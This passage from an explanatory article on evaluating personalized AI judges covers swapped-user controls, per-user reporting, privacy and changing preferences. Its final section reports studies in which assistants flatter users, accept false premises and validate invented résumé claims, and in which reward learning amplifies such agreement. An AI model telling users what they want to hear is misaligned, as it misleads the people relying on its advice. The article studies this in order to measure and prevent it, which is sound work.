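The second judge's scores change with the user, but D shows that the change is unrelated to which answer fits. The third judge responds to the difference between the users, but not enough to recommend the checklist to the manager, and only the manager's own ratings reveal that mistake.

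Comparing a judge with a user-blind baseline shows whether the profile improved the judge's choices. Here the profile didn't help, because all three judges recommend the walkthrough to both people and are right half the time. The comparison is also useful at higher accuracies. If 75% of users prefer the walkthrough, a personalized judge with 70% accuracy does worse than one that recommends it to everybody.

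### Swapping users without swapping topics

A swapped-user control can mislead if the users' histories are about different subjects. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a system that sorts news articles into 15 categories, using six earlier articles from the user's history. Replacing that history with a random user's lowered accuracy by 10.1 percentage points. But a system trained without any history was only 2.3 points less accurate than the one with the right history, so the random history was much worse than none.

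The subjects of the articles seem to explain most of the loss. When the researchers replaced each history with just the categories of its articles, the gap between the right user and a random one was still 86% as large. Using the history of a user who had similar articles reduced the loss from 10.1 points to 3.6, and using an artificial history made of other people's articles, matched by category and similarity, reduced it to 0.9.

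The choice of baseline also affects how much the history appears to help. Hiding the history from a system trained with it lowered accuracy by 4.8 points, about twice the 2.3-point difference from a system trained without it. Part of the larger loss may come from removing an input the system had learned to rely on.

The advantage over a similar user's history was 3.2 points for users in the training data but 0.65 points for new users, and the smaller advantage could be due to chance. An evaluation should therefore include users whose data the developer didn't use for training.

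The study tested a classifier, but a judge of answers could make the same mistake. If the developer replaces the applicant's history with that of someone who writes only about gardening, the judge may lower its scores because the history seems irrelevant. Swapping the applicant's history with the manager's is a better test because both are preparing for interviews. *Less Is Personal* (2026) uses similar controls, replacing a user's records with other users' records that have similar content. It also has people compare the resulting texts without knowing which method produced each one.

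### Reporting results for each user

A judge that is right for 95% of the applicant's pairs and 45% of the manager's still averages 70%. Reporting results for each user reveals that it fails the manager, but only with enough ratings per user. If a judge's true accuracy for someone is 70%, the standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / n)

where n is the number of pairs that the person rated. This is about 20 percentage points for 5 pairs and 5 points for 100.

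With few test articles per user, the effect of personalization can look concentrated in a few people even when it is the same for everyone. Romanova and colleagues had about five test articles per user, and in one of their analyses, a tenth of users accounted for 51% of the total effect of having the right history. The effect looked almost equally concentrated when they reassigned the results at random, as if every user had the same underlying effect. Developers should therefore publish the number of ratings per user along with the results.

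Few customers would rate 100 pairs of answers. A developer could recruit a smaller panel of people willing to rate many answers to their own questions, but the panel would cover fewer kinds of users.

### New users, privacy and changing preferences

A new user has no history to learn from. With two earlier texts on Amazon reviews, the best imitation passed PARL-A's rubrics slightly more often than the user's own text did. The two were nearly tied with five texts, and the user's own text led by 0.019 with eight. SynthesizeMe needed less history, beating a judge without user information on Chatbot Arena with five past choices. Each further choice added about 0.8 percentage points. If the applicant has never used the assistant, a user-blind score is probably the best starting point, along with a question about how much time they have.

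A detailed history can also reveal private information, such as an illness or a job search. *PERSONAJUDGE* raises this concern about its recorded explanations and interface logs. The explanations also take about five times as long to collect per item as the logs. Written rubrics and personas have a privacy advantage because users can read and correct them. A developer could also store a few criteria instead of the original texts, though even one criterion can reveal something sensitive. Swapped-user controls need particular care because they combine one person's history with another person's request.

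PARL assumes that preferences stay the same. Suppose the manager started using bullet points halfway through the ten texts in the history. At its strictest setting, PARL would keep neither "uses bullet points" nor "avoids bullet points", so the rubric would omit the manager's latest preference. Using only the newest texts would capture the change but leave less evidence of the manager's other preferences.

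### When the user is wrong

Suppose the applicant has listed an invented job on their résumé, believes this is harmless, and asks how to talk about it in the interview. They might prefer help doing so to a warning against it. An evaluator that accurately predicts the applicant's ratings would then reward the worse advice. Ryan and colleagues warn that personalization could increase sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to tell users what they want to hear. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for several forms of sycophancy, including accepting a user's false statements, confirming memories that the assistant doesn't have, and always taking the user's side in moral dilemmas.

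Rubrics can encourage sycophancy even when their stated purpose doesn't mention agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) asked a model to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views". They then trained a small Llama model with each rubric, and also with one that emphasized the opposite value. Rubrics that emphasized the original values led to inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of answers, compared with 36.9% for their opposites. The researchers had picked 20 values likely to have this effect. With 20 random values, the effect went in both directions.

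Information about the user had a larger effect. Across 14 models, placing the user's own profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference. The experiment tested models answering questions, so it doesn't show whether a judge given a profile would become more tolerant of inappropriate agreement.

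Learning from human choices can cause the same problem. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that if raters favor answers that accept a false premise, a reward model can learn to score agreement above correctness, and training an assistant on that reward can strengthen the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for agreement in three sets of human choices, often in cases where the user was right. But for invalid moral or interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 23 percentage points more often than the rejected answer was.

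Their own grader counts agreement as a fault only if the user's claim called for correction. It first classifies the claim, for example as valid, invalid or a matter of values, and then classifies how the answer responds to it. The grader matched the majority of three human raters on 275 of 299 answers.

A personalized evaluation can use the same separation. The applicant's preferences can determine how gentle and how long the warning about the invented job should be, but an answer that omits the warning should fail the shared requirements.
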